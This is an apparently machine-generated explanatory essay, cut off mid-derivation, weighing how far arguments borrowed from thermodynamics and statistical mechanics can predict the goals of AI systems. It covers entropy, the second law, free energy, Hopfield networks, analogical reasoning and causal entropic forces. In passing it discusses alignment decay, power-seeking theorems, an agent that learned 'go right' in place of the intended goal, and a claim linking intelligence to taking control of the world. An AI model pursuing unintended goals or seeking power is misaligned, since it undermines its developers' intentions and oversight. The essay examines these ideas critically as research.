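# How much weight arguments from physics deserve in predicting AI goals

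## The arguments and the physics they use

Several arguments about the goals AI systems will have apply a result from physics, or a way of reasoning that physicists use, to machines that learn. Most of the borrowed material comes from thermodynamics, the study of heat and work, and from statistical mechanics, which explains thermodynamics by counting the ways a system's parts can be arranged. A sound argument of this kind would support predictions about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Whether it is sound depends largely on whether the conditions behind the physical result also hold for the AI system.

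The second law of thermodynamics holds, roughly, that the disorder of a system left to itself does not decrease. People have used it to support two quite different predictions about AI. One comes from Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded a computing-hardware company and, under the name Beff Jezos, effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for rapid technological progress. When Fridman brings up the second law in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon answers that the universe "wants to produce more entropy", that living things produce it far more efficiently than a rock of similar mass, and that life therefore tends to grow. The movement's newsletter post *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* applies this idea to machines, arguing that higher forms of intelligence will be statistically favored because they find and use more resources, and that intelligence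 will have to move to non-biological hardware to reach the stars. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, similarly describe the development and scaling of systems, including neural networks, as "innate, physical imperatives of the universe".

Fadli (2025), in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, uses an analogy with the same law to draw a gloomier conclusion about alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers intended. Fadli defines an "ethical entropy" over a list of goals a system might have. It is zero when all the probability is on one goal and highest when every goal is equally probable. Fadli argues that a system in training drifts through the space of its possible settings, much as a gas spreads to fill its container. On this view, alignment decays unless somebody keeps working to restore it, because misaligned settings fill far more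 of that space than aligned ones. In a follow-up, *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025), Fadli reports measuring this entropy in language models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, also cite the second law, for the narrower case of a society of AI agents that learns only from its own output.

The two predictions do not strictly contradict each other, since AI could spread and lose its alignment at the same time. But Verdon is talking about the entropy of the universe, which a growing civilization raises by burning fuel, while Fadli is talking about how probability is spread over the goals of a single system.

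The second law is only one of the borrowed results. Six families of argument draw on physics in this way:

- Entropy maximization: intelligence is at bottom a tendency to keep as many futures open as possible, which one can write as maximizing an entropy over future paths.
- The second law: because entropy rises, AI will expand, or its alignment will decay.
- Free energy: whatever keeps itself in existence acts so as to minimize a "variational free energy", a bound on how surprising its observations are, and this fixes what agents prefer.
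- Power-seeking theorems: for most goals one could give an agent, the best course of action keeps options open, much as most arrangements of a gas are disordered.
- Counting of goals: far more of the goals compatible with a system's training are unintended than intended, so training will probably produce an unintended one.
- Equilibrium: training, or the behavior of the trained system, settles into a steady state from which one can work out what the system will do.

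### Microstates, macrostates and entropy

A complete description of ten coins on a tray lists which face each coin shows. Physicists call such a description a microstate, and there are 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 1,024 of them. A coarser description, called a macrostate, gives only the number of heads. Many microstates can share the same macrostate. One microstate has ten heads, ten microstates have nine heads, and 252 have five. If every microstate is equally probable, five heads is 252 times as likely as ten.

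The imbalance grows quickly with the number of parts. OpenStax's *Statistical Interpretation of Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, a section of a college physics textbook, uses 100 coins as an example. Only one arrangement gives 100 heads, while about 10²⁹ give 50, and the chance of getting between 40 and 60 heads is 96 percent. A cubic centimeter of gas at atmospheric pressure and 0 °C has about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ atoms. With that many atoms, an orderly arrangement, such as all of them in one corner, is so unlikely that nobody has ever seen one arise by itself.

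Entropy puts this count on a convenient scale. For a macrostate with W microstates, Boltzmann's formula is

S = k ln W,

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant that supplies the physical units. With k set to 1, ten heads has entropy ln 1 = 0 and five heads has entropy ln 252, about 5.53. The logarithm is there so that entropies add: two trays side by side have W × W joint arrangements, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Information theory has a more general formula, −Σ p ln p, which takes the probability p of each possibility and measures how widely probability spreads over them. When W possibilities are equally probable it gives ln W again. This is the formula that Fadli applies to goals, and one can apply it to anything that has probabilities, whether or not heat or molecules come into it.

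All of these numbers assume that each arrangement is equally likely, which OpenStax calls a "crucial assumption". Whether that is true depends on the coins. Suppose each coin lands heads nine times in ten. Ten heads then has a probability of about 35 percent, while five heads has a probability of about 0.15 percent, even though 252 arrangements produce it. The number of arrangements hasn't changed, but they are no longer equally likely, so the orderly outcome is now more than 200 times as likely as the disorderly one.

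The positions and speeds of molecules vary continuously, so one cannot count the possibilities as one can with coins. One needs a measure, which is a rule for how large each region of possibilities is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) sets out a framework in which the entropy of a macrostate is k times the logarithm of the measure of its region. Volume is a natural choice of measure for systems that obey Hamilton's equations of motion, because Liouville's theorem guarantees that a region of possibilities keeps its volume over time, even if its shape changes. Any statement that "most" possibilities have some property depends on a choice of measure, whether the possibilities are molecular arrangements or goals.

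### The second law and isolation

A tray holds ten coins, all showing heads. Once a second, someone picks a coin at random and tosses it fairly. The first toss leaves ten heads or produces nine. After a few dozen tosses the tray will usually show between four and six heads. Over a long run it spends equal time in each of the 1,024 possible arrangements, so it shows five heads about a quarter of the time. The tray becomes disordered because there are more disorderly arrangements than orderly ones, not because any force pulls the coins toward disorder.

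The second law is statistical in the same way, with molecular collisions in place of coin tosses. The entropy of an isolated system is overwhelmingly likely to stay the same or rise if the system is large. Ten coins return to all heads about once in 1,024 tosses. If 100 coins are tossed together every second, OpenStax calculates that all heads or all tails will come up about once in 2 × 10²² years.

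The number of arrangements does not produce this behavior by itself. If the coins were glued to the tray, five heads would still have 252 arrangements, but a tray showing ten heads would never change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same point against defining equilibrium purely by counting, because the definition would pick out an equilibrium even for a system in which nothing ever changed. To get from "most arrangements are disordered" to "the system will become disordered", one also needs to know that the system moves in a way that takes it through the possible arrangements.

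The other condition is that the system must be isolated, meaning that it exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything else. Someone can lower the entropy of the coins to zero by turning every tail to heads. This breaks no physical law, because the person's body gives off heat and the total entropy of the coins, person and room goes up. A refrigerator also lowers the entropy of its contents while giving off heat to the room. Physicists call a system closed if it exchanges energy but not matter. The Earth is very nearly closed, as Zhu and Zhu note, but it is far from isolated because it absorbs sunlight and emits infrared radiation.

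Entropy can also fall in machine learning. A program that generates images may start from random noise, which has high entropy, and work toward a structured distribution that resembles its data. *Thermodynamic AI and the fluctuation frontier* (2023) explains that this is physically possible because the second law forbids such a decrease only in an isolated system, so hardware that performs the task cannot be isolated.

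### Temperature, the Boltzmann distribution and free energy

Most systems of interest exchange energy with their surroundings, and equal weighting no longer holds for them. Suppose a coin has one unit of energy when it shows tails and none when it shows heads, much as a small magnet has more energy when it points against a magnetic field than along it. Suppose also that the tray exchanges energy with a large room, and that the tray and room together are isolated. Then every joint arrangement of the tray and room is equally probable.

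If the coins take an amount of energy E, the room has that much less, and a room with less energy has fewer arrangements open to it. Temperature measures how many fewer. By definition, 1/T is the rate at which the room's entropy rises as it gains energy (with k still set to 1), so giving up E costs the room E/T of entropy and divides the number of its arrangements by exp(E/T). A particular arrangement of the coins therefore has a probability proportional to

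exp(−E/T).

This is the Boltzmann distribution. At very high temperature the energy hardly matters, and all 1,024 arrangements are about equally probable again. Near zero temperature the coins almost always show ten heads. Boltzmann reached a formula of the same form in 1877 by counting the ways to distribute particles over cells of different energy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, his derivation assumes that the particles do not interact, so it works for a thin gas but not for liquids and solids. The argument from the room assumes only that the system is in weak contact with much larger surroundings.

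Between the extremes, energy and entropy compete. Ten heads has the least energy, but five heads has 252 times as many arrangements. To find the probability of a macrostate, multiply the number of its arrangements, W, by the weight of each:

W exp(−E/T) = exp(−(E − T ln W)/T) = exp(−F/T), with F = E − TS.

F is the thermodynamic free energy, energy minus temperature times entropy. The most probable macrostate has the lowest F, so physicists say that a system held at a fixed temperature minimizes its free energy. The figures for the ten coins at T = 1 are as follows.

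| Heads | Arrangements | Entropy | Probability if all arrangements count equally | Free energy at T = 1 | Probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 4.4% |
| 9 | 10 | 2.30 | 1.0% | −1.30 | 16.0% |
| 8 | 45 | 3.81 | 4.4% | −1.81 | 26.6% |
| 7 | 120 | 4.79 | 11.7% | −1.79 | 26.0% |
| 6 | 210 | 5.35 | 20.5% | −1.35 | 16.8% |
| 5 | 252 | 5.53 | 24.6% | −0.53 | 7.4% |

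Eight heads has the lowest free energy by a narrow margin, although it has neither the least energy nor the greatest entropy. Free energy is called "free" because it also limits how much work one can extract from a system at a given temperature. Verdon uses the term in this sense when describing life as a fire that seeks out free energy. The variational free energy in the third family of arguments is a statistical quantity with a similar formula.

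### Equilibrium

In physics, a system is in equilibrium when it is in a steady state with no net flow between any two states. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, which is only that something has stopped changing. For example, a machine might light a red lamp, then a green one, then a blue one, then red again, so that over a long run each lamp is lit for a third of the time. That share never changes, so the machine is in a steady state, but it is not in equilibrium because it always cycles in the same direction. A living body is also steady without being in equilibrium, since it holds its temperature near 37 °C only because food comes in and heat goes out.

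The coins at T = 1 pass the stricter test. Each toss now has to land heads about 73 percent of the time to match the Boltzmann weights. Once the tray has settled, about 20 tosses in every hundred turn a head into a tail, and about 20 turn a tail into a head. Steps between any two arrangements that differ in one coin are also equally frequent in both directions, a condition known as detailed balance. This condition makes it possible to work out the relative probabilities of states from how the system moves between them. A coin showing tails turns to heads in 73 percent of its tosses, and one showing heads turns to tails in 27 percent. For the two steps to occur equally often, the arrangement with the head must be 73/27, or about 2.7, times as probable as the one with the tail. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 1, which at T = 1 is the difference in energy between the two arrangements.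 "Equilibrium" has other meanings in other fields, such as game theory, where it can mean a set of strategies that no player has reason to change alone.

### Policies, rewards and goals

A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chat assistants, is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Developers train it in stages, which *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) summarizes for mathematicians. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program then adjusts the parameters to reduce the surprise, defined as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one quarter gives a surprise of about 1.39, and one half gives about 0.69. Averaged over all human writing, the surprise cannot fall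 below the entropy of that writing.

Further stages turn the pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions and suits people's preferences. Some of these stages use reinforcement learning. For example, the model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, and a checking program gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one. The training program then changes the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The rule that assigns the scores is the reward function. Training changes the policy, which is the rule that gives the system's action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

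The reward function is part of the training process, and the trained system need not pursue what it rewards. A goal is something the system reliably steers toward across situations, including ones not seen in training. A system might come to pursue reward itself, but Levine notes that trained agents often do not, especially in conditions unlike their training, and cites experiments by Langosco and colleagues as an example. They trained an agent on a video game whose object was to reach a coin, which was at the far right of every training level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skillfully to the right, because "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards throughout training.

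Which of the two a system learns depends on details of the network and of how it receives its inputs. Levine poses a problem for mathematicians about a one-dimensional version of the game. The coin appears at a random place in a small fraction of training episodes, and the problem is to find the probability that the network ends up going right wherever the coin is. A theorem for linear policies, the simplest kind, shows that the result depends on how the inputs are encoded and not on the random starting values of the parameters. Levine lists the problem as open for two-layer networks of finite width, even when the width is two and the coin never moves in training.

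## When a result from physics carries over to another subject

When researchers can't yet derive what a network will learn, they can try reasoning from a system they understand better. Philosophers call this an argument from analogy. It starts from known similarities between a source system and a target system, and concludes that the target probably shares a further feature of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from 1934. The pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds on mice, and one of them, meperidine, made their tails curve into an S, an effect he knew only from morphine. He guessed that meperidine would also relieve pain, and later tests on animals and people confirmed that it did.

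Other arguments of the same form are worthless. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gives an example. The relation "has the same color as" between swans follows the same logical rules as the relation "has the same length as" between line segments. Swans of one color often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect line segments of one length to do so. Nobody has yet found a general rule that separates good analogies from bad ones by their form alone.

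### Shared equations and shared causes

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who wrote about analogies in the 1960s, distinguished formal analogies from material ones. Two systems are formally analogous if they obey the same equations. For example, the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the rate of flow times a constant. A solution to a problem about pipes therefore also solves the matching problem about wires, as long as both equations hold. But either equation can fail while the other still holds. A wire's resistance changes when it heats up, and the pressure difference along a pipe is no longer proportional to the flow once the flow becomes turbulent.

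Hesse used "material analogy" to mean a resemblance that people can notice before they have a theory, such as the one between an echo and a reflection. In a broader sense, two systems are materially analogous if they share the causes that make the equations hold. Hesse also required that the known similarities be causally connected, in the source, to the feature being carried over, and that the target not be known to lack anything essential to the source.

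The theory of heat shows why the last requirement matters. Heat passes from hot regions to cold ones much as a fluid passes from high pressure to low, and this comparison helped physicists develop the theory of heat conduction, whose equation engineers still use. The comparison also suggested that heat, like a fluid, is conserved. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Joule and others had shown that it is not, because heat and work can turn into each other.

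Hesse's demand for observable resemblance is probably too strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schrödinger guessed the form of a relativistic wave equation from purely mathematical similarities. The philosopher Doreen Fraser found that physicists carried an important set of methods between statistical mechanics and quantum field theory on formal grounds alone, although the two subjects differ physically. So a formal analogy can be an excellent source of hypotheses, but in these cases physicists could then check the borrowed mathematics within the new subject.

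Paul Bartha, another philosopher, first requires that someone can clearly state the link inside the source that produces the result. His second condition is that there is no known reason why the same kind of link could not hold in the target. One of his examples is the guess that a cube has the largest volume of any box with the same surface area, based on the fact that a square has the largest area of any rectangle with the same perimeter.

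To judge the guess, one looks at the proof for rectangles. For sides a and b, a theorem about averages gives

√(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2,

with equality only when a = b. Fixing the perimeter fixes the right-hand side, so the area ab is largest for a square. For a box, let p, q and r be the areas of the three different faces. The surface area is 2(p + q + r) and the volume is √(pqr). The same theorem holds for three numbers:

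∛(pqr) ≤ (p + q + r)/3,

with equality only when p = q = r. Fixing the surface area again fixes the right-hand side, so the cube has the largest volume. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, but none of the differences affects this proof.

By the same test, coins glued to a tray differ from loose ones in the one respect that matters, because nothing moves them from one arrangement to another.

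### Local facts

John Norton, a philosopher of physics, doubts that any list of conditions can settle whether a result carries over. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he argues that each analogical inference rests on a particular fact about the systems involved, which he calls the "fact of analogy". Scientists must investigate whether it is true, and other similarities between the systems matter little.

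Norton's main illustration is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew and then joined the bright part, just as sunrise on Earth lights the peaks before the plains. Norton points out that Galileo could equally have compared the moon to a head turning in lamplight, where the tip of the nose lights up first. The argument depended on the fact that the dark patches were shadows cast by straight rays of light. Given that fact, the geometry of triangles yields the heights of the mountains, about four miles for the tallest.

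A second case has numbers that engineers can check. Osborne Reynolds, a nineteenth-century engineer, proposed that a fluid in a pipe loses momentum and heat to the walls by the same mechanism. In its exact form, the Reynolds analogy is

f/8 = St,

where the friction factor f measures the loss of momentum and the Stanton number St measures the transfer of heat. The equation would be very useful if it always held, because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. Engineers therefore tested it. It fails for smooth flow and for liquids in turbulent flow, and it is a rather poor approximation for gases in turbulent flow. They learned this by measuring, with no help from a general theory of analogy.

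Bartha (2020), replying to Norton, agrees that no universal formal scheme for analogies exists. In practice, Norton's approach works well when the shared fact is plain, but gives little guidance when that fact is in doubt. It is usually in doubt in arguments about the goals of AI systems, since people disagree about whether training resembles the physical process at all.

### Targets that nobody can reach

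Philosophers have recently argued over whether an experiment on one system can confirm a claim about another that nobody can observe. Their main example is Stephen Hawking's prediction in the 1970s that black holes emit faint thermal radiation, at a temperature proportional to the strength of gravity at their surface. The radiation from known black holes would be too weak to detect against the cosmic microwave background.

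In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed studying a fluid instead of a black hole. Where a fluid flows faster than sound, sound waves heading upstream cannot escape, just as light cannot escape from a black hole. If the speed of sound and the density are constant and the flow has the right profile, the equations for sound in the fluid match those for light near a black hole, up to a constant factor. The calculation that predicts radiation from a black hole then predicts that the fluid radiates sound. This sound is hard to detect in water, because its predicted temperature is around a millionth of a degree above absolute zero, while the water is about 300 degrees above it. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting the effect in an extremely cold gas.

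Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017) argue in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* that analogue experiments can support Hawking's prediction about black holes, but only under strict conditions. The models of the experiment and the black hole must have matching equations. There must also be evidence from outside both models that the equations are reliable in the circumstances that matter, because the black hole model might be wrong in those circumstances.

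Gravity and the electric force both fall off as 1/r², where r is the distance between two bodies. Part of the reason is that space has three dimensions. The forces would fall off as 1/r in two dimensions and as 1/r³ in four. Another part is that the particles that carry both forces have no mass. The carriers of the weak nuclear force do have mass, and that force does not follow the 1/r² law. Someone who knows these reasons has grounds to expect gravity and electricity to follow the same law, and also knows under what conditions to expect the match to fail.

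For black holes, the outside evidence would have to address a flaw in Hawking's calculation, which traces the radiation back to wavelengths so short that nobody trusts the underlying theory there. The fluid model has a similar flaw, because a fluid is made of atoms and its equations fail at that scale. If many different fluids radiate anyway, perhaps the radiation does not depend on such small-scale details. Theorems support this by deriving the radiation from a few general conditions.

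Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that this begs the question, because carrying the result over from fluids assumes that Hawking's framework describes real black holes, which a detection was supposed to help establish. Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, accept that the theorems are little help without separate evidence that black holes meet the conditions. But they think Crowther and colleagues' argument would also rule out sound inferences such as Galileo's. He had not confirmed that light travels in straight lines on the moon, and his observations still supported his conclusion. They think physicists can recognize some similarities, such as a stable horizon and an upper limit on the speed of waves, without assuming Hawking's model, and that these similarities give the fluid experiments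 some weight, though not much.

Even the supporters of analogue experiments expect limited gains from them. In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016), Dardashti, Hartmann, Thébault and Winsberg use probability theory to estimate how much these experiments should raise confidence in Hawking's prediction. With plausible starting probabilities, confidence approaches a limit short of certainty, no matter how many kinds of analogue system physicists try.

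Developers can record every parameter of an existing trained network and test its behavior as often as they like, so they can measure its properties directly instead of inferring them from those of a gas. AI systems that nobody has built are harder to predict. Data from today's systems are the obvious basis for predictions about them, but those predictions also need some reason from outside that data to think that the relevant features will persist.

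### A network with an energy function

The clearest success in carrying physics over to machine learning is a network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. It consists of units that each have the value +1 or −1, like small magnets that point up or down. A number called a weight, wᵢⱼ, sets how strongly unit j influences unit i. At each step the network picks one unit i and adds up the influences on it:

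hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ,

where sⱼ is the value of unit j. The unit becomes +1 if hᵢ is positive and −1 if it is negative, and stays as it is if hᵢ is zero.

Suppose that influence is mutual, so that wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, and that no unit influences itself. Then one can define an energy

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

which has the same form as the energy of a set of interacting magnets. The terms that involve unit i add up to −sᵢhᵢ. When the unit switches to match the sign of hᵢ, this changes from +|hᵢ| to −|hᵢ|, so the energy falls by 2|hᵢ|. No step can raise the energy. Since there are only finitely many states, the energy cannot fall forever, and the network must settle into a state where no unit wants changing.

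This makes the network a memory. Four units store one pattern if each weight equals the product of the pattern's values at the two units it connects. When the units match the pattern, each of the six pairs contributes −1, so the energy is −6. If one unit is wrong, three pairs contribute +1 and the other three −1, so the energy is 0. The next time the network updates the wrong unit, it corrects the error and the energy returns to −6. The network also has one unintended memory, the pattern with every sign reversed, whose energy is also −6.

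The proof requires any two units to influence each other in the same way. Suppose instead that unit A copies unit B, while B takes the opposite value to A. If both start at +1 and the network updates them in turn, starting with B, the pair goes through (+1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, +1), then returns to (+1, +1) and repeats. No energy function could fall at every step, because the pair returns to the state it started in.

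Hopfield built his network to satisfy the assumption, so the result is a theorem about the network. The theorem holds even though E is not a physical energy and a computer running the network uses electricity while E falls. Physicists also used methods developed for disordered magnets to predict how many random patterns such a network can hold. Recall breaks down abruptly once the number of patterns passes about 14 percent of the number of units, or roughly 140 patterns for 1,000 units. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski later added randomness to the updates, producing a network called a Boltzmann machine whose states follow the Boltzmann distribution in the long run.

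Developers of language models do not generally require influence to be mutual, so anyone who claims that such a model has an energy function of this kind has to prove it separately.

### Energy in economics

Economists also borrowed from the physics of energy, and scholars still disagree about what they gained. In *More Heat than Light* (1989), the historian of economics Philip Mirowski argued that the founders of neoclassical economics modeled their theory on it in the 1870s. A ball on a hillside feels a force toward lower ground, and the force is proportional to the slope of its potential energy. In the new economics, utility, a measure of how well a person's purchases satisfy them, took the place of energy, and prices took the place of forces. A consumer who spends a fixed budget as well as possible, and buys some of every good, satisfies

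∂U/∂xᵢ = λpᵢ

for each good i. Here U is utility, xᵢ is the amount of the good, pᵢ is its price, and λ is the extra utility that one more unit of money would bring. Prices are therefore proportional to the slopes of utility.

Mirowski objected that the economists borrowed the slopes without the conservation law. In a physical system without friction, potential and kinetic energy add up to a constant. In economics, the counterpart would be that utility and spending add up to a constant, which hardly any economist would defend. Mirowski argued that the founders never confronted this problem and kept the prestige of physics without the principle that gave energy its meaning.

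His critics answer that economists never needed a conservation law. The equation follows from maximizing a function within a budget, which is ordinary mathematics no matter who used it first. A small calculation supports them. If utility U is always positive, replacing it with U² leaves the consumer's ranking of baskets of goods unchanged, so the consumer makes the same choices, though the value of λ changes. But if U plus spending stayed constant while U varied, U² plus spending would not. A conservation law for utility would therefore have no clear meaning in a theory where only the ranking matters, and the theory can predict what people buy without one.

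Mirowski may still be right about the history and the prestige. But whether or not he is, physics doesn't support the economic theory. Whether the theory is true depends on whether people choose consistently, and economists have to study people's choices to find that out.

### Choosing analogies for AI

Physics is one of many sources of analogies in debates about AI. People have also compared advanced AI to an alien species, an engineered virus and nuclear weapons. Critics complain that people choose these comparisons to suit conclusions they already hold. For example, one popular analogy likens training an AI system to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and dangerous when grown. Someone who expected AI to be safe could choose a golden retriever instead. The chimpanzee analogy does show that a friendly appearance can be misleading, and so that a system could turn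 out to have bad goals, but it doesn't show that this is likely.

The critics make a similar complaint about arguments from evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, but most people do not make that their aim in life, and some people conclude from this that AI systems will not adopt the aims they are trained for. Comparing training to what a person learns in one lifetime might lead to a different conclusion. The critics prefer detailed models and direct evidence. When people do use analogies to estimate a probability, they should collect all the relevant cases, not only the convenient ones.

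Defenders of analogies reply that there is little else to reason from when predicting systems more capable than any that exist. Extending current trends is also a comparison, though a less obvious one, because it assumes that the future will resemble the past. An explicit analogy at least lets others see and criticize its assumptions. Despite its differences from machine learning, evolution is also one of the few known processes that have produced general intelligence, so it would be odd to ignore it.

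Both sides have a point, because they have different uses for analogies in mind. An analogy can be a good reason to investigate a possibility but a poor reason to consider it likely. Choosing analogies to suit a conclusion does the most harm in the second use, and borrowing an equation from physics doesn't prevent it. Someone who wants to predict that AI will expand can cite the growth of entropy, and someone who wants to predict stability can cite equilibrium.

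Physics offers AI research useful habits as well as comparisons. Physicists are practiced at finding the few quantities that govern a system at a given scale, and at working out simplified limits to check a theory against. They also expect a theory to fit with what is known in other areas. Ptolemy's circles upon circles could predict the positions of the planets about as well as Kepler's laws, but only Kepler's laws fitted the mechanics that came later. These habits could help researchers who have many measurements of neural networks but few theories that explain them.

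The same habits can mislead. Physicists like simple assumptions, such as that a quantity follows a bell curve, but web text and the engineering details of a large model may not fit them. Physicists also learned which details they can safely ignore through long experience with physical systems. Nobody has comparable experience with trained networks, so an approximation that is safe for a gas needs to be tested again on a network.

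### Four checks

The cases above suggest four questions to ask about any argument that applies a result from physics to AI. If an argument fails one of them, its conclusion may still be true, but the physics adds little or no support.

1. **Which assumption produces the result in physics?** For Hopfield's network it is mutual influence between units. For a gas that fills its container, it is motion through the possible arrangements, together with a choice of measure. It may not be the assumption that people mention when they cite the result.

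2. **Does the trained system satisfy that assumption?** The question concerns the system that training actually produces, which may differ from an idealized agent defined by a goal. If the system satisfies the assumption by construction, the result is a theorem about it and no analogy is needed. If the assumption holds only under certain conditions, someone has to check them, as engineers did for the Reynolds analogy. If nobody can say what the assumption would mean for a trained system, the two subjects share only a vocabulary.

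3. **Can one measure each borrowed quantity in the trained system?** If two reasonable lists of goals give different entropies, a claim that the entropy is rising needs a reason to prefer one of the lists.

4. **Does the argument predict something that a rival without physics does not?** Suppose one person expects AI systems to drift from their makers' intentions because entropy increases, and another expects it because developers reward the wrong behavior. If a system does drift, both were right, and the drift is no evidence for the physics. A formula for how fast it drifts, and for what would slow it down, could tell the two explanations apart, much as the 14 percent limit gave researchers a definite number to test in Hopfield's network.

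## Intelligence as entropy maximization

The best-known attempt to derive intelligence from entropy is *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013). It describes simulations of simple mechanical systems with an added force that pushed each system toward states with more varied futures. One system swung up a pole and balanced it. In another, a disc used a smaller disc to free an object from a tube. Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that "we basically view this as a grand unified theory of intelligence". He has also suggested that trying to take control of the world may give rise to intelligence, rather than result from it. If he is right, one can predict something about an intelligent machine's goals without knowing how its developers trained it.

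### A force that depends on the future

Entropy can produce real forces. A rubber band contains long chain molecules that have many crumpled arrangements and few straight ones, so random jostling tends to crumple them, and a stretched band pulls back. The force is

F = T ∇S,

where T is the temperature, S is the entropy of the present macrostate, and ∇S, the gradient, gives the direction in which S rises fastest and how steeply it rises.

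Wissner-Gross and Freer replace present arrangements with future paths. A microstate is now a whole path that the system might follow from the present until some later time τ, called the horizon. A macrostate consists of all the paths that start from the same present state x₀. Its entropy is

S_c(x₀, τ) = −k Σ Pr(path | x₀) ln Pr(path | x₀),

with an integral in place of the sum when the paths vary continuously. The causal entropic force is then T_c ∇S_c. The constant T_c has the units of a temperature, but no thermometer could measure it, and it simply sets how strong the force is. The force vanishes if the system behaves in the same way everywhere, if the horizon shrinks to zero, or if nothing is random, since each state then has only one future.

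Suppose someone stands in a hallway with two doors. The left door opens into a closet, where the only possible next step is to stay, so the entropy one step ahead is ln 1 = 0. The right door opens onto a landing with doors to three rooms. If the three rooms are equally likely, the entropy one step ahead is ln 3, or about 1.10, which is higher than the closet's, so the force points to the right.

How often the person should go right depends on how one weights the paths. Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, apply the idea to groups of animals and give every future path the same probability. In their example, one door leads to four futures and the other to one, so an agent takes the first door with probability 4/5. By the same rule, the person in the hallway goes right with probability 3/4. But someone who tosses a fair coin in the hallway goes right half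 the time and reaches each of the three rooms on the right with probability 1/6. The floor plan gives no reason to prefer either weighting. Mann and Garnett justify equal weighting as the most ignorant assumption an observer can make, and say that the animals are not themselves trying to maximize entropy.

Wissner-Gross and Freer propose the force as a generalization of known physics and then study what it would do. The second law does not supply the missing justification for the force, because the law concerns a system's present entropy and does not require any system to move toward states with more varied futures.

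### The four simulations

In every simulation, Wissner-Gross and Freer chose which parts the force would act on, and they supplied the randomness through a heat reservoir that acted only on those parts. Interesting behavior appeared when the force was strong compared with the system's energies and the time horizon was longer than the system's natural timescale.

In the simplest case, the force pushed a particle in a two-dimensional box to the center, the point farthest from the walls. Under ordinary diffusion, by contrast, the particle's average position would drift toward the center, but its most likely position would stay where it began. The designers supplied the box, and its walls are the only reason one place differs from another.

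In the second simulation, a pole hangs from a cart, and the force acts only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that from the upright position the cart can easily send the pole to any other angle. A spinning pole would also pass through many angles, but it would always rotate in the same direction, which limits the variety of its angular momentum. Nobody specified the upright position as a target, but to get this result the researchers had to choose a force strong enough to lift the pole and a horizon longer than the time the pole needs to swing through half a circle.

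The third example is modeled on tool-use tests for chimpanzees and crows. The force acts on a large disc, which represents the animal. A smaller disc lies outside a tube that is too narrow for the large one, and a third disc is fixed inside the tube. The large disc knocked the small one into the tube, where it hit the third disc and set it free. The designers chose sizes that let the small disc enter the tube, and a third disc that a collision would release. They also calculated path entropy over all the discs, including the one in the tube, so freeing it raised the entropy directly. This took the place of the food that usually motivates an animal in such a test.

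The fourth simulation has two "animal" discs in separate compartments, each with its own entropic force. A string connects two light handles and runs around a bar that carries a target object. The discs lined up, pushed down on both handles together and pulled the object to where they could reach it. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag so that pulling together would exert much more force than pulling separately, and started the discs in uneven positions so that they had to coordinate their timing. These choices make the puzzle a reasonable copy of the animal test, but they also ensure that cooperation makes the most futures reachable.

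To compute the force, a program must also predict how the whole system would respond to each push. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that real agents might do this by sampling imagined futures from a learned model of their world. Much of what people call intelligence goes into learning such a model, but the simulations start with one already built in.

### Kappen's objection

The physicist Hilbert Kappen raised a more basic problem within months. He argued in *Comment* (2013) that in systems like these the path entropy is the same from every starting point, so its gradient is zero and there is no force.

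A walker on a row of squares shows why. At each step the walker tosses a fair coin and moves one square left or right, or stays in place if a wall blocks the move. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally probable results, and each gives a different path, so the path entropy is ln 1,024, or about 6.93, whichever square the walker starts on. A walker who starts near a wall can reach fewer squares than one who starts in the middle, but has the same number of paths.

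The general argument has three steps. First, if each step depends only on the present state, the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the path entropy is the sum, over all the steps, of the average entropy of a single step. Second, suppose that each step consists of a predictable movement plus random noise that follows a bell curve with variance ν. With k set to 1 and one dimension of movement, the entropy of the step is

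½ ln(2πeν).

The predictable part is missing from this formula because it shifts the bell curve without widening it. Third, if ν is the same in every state, N steps have a total entropy of

S_c = (N/2) ln(2πeν),

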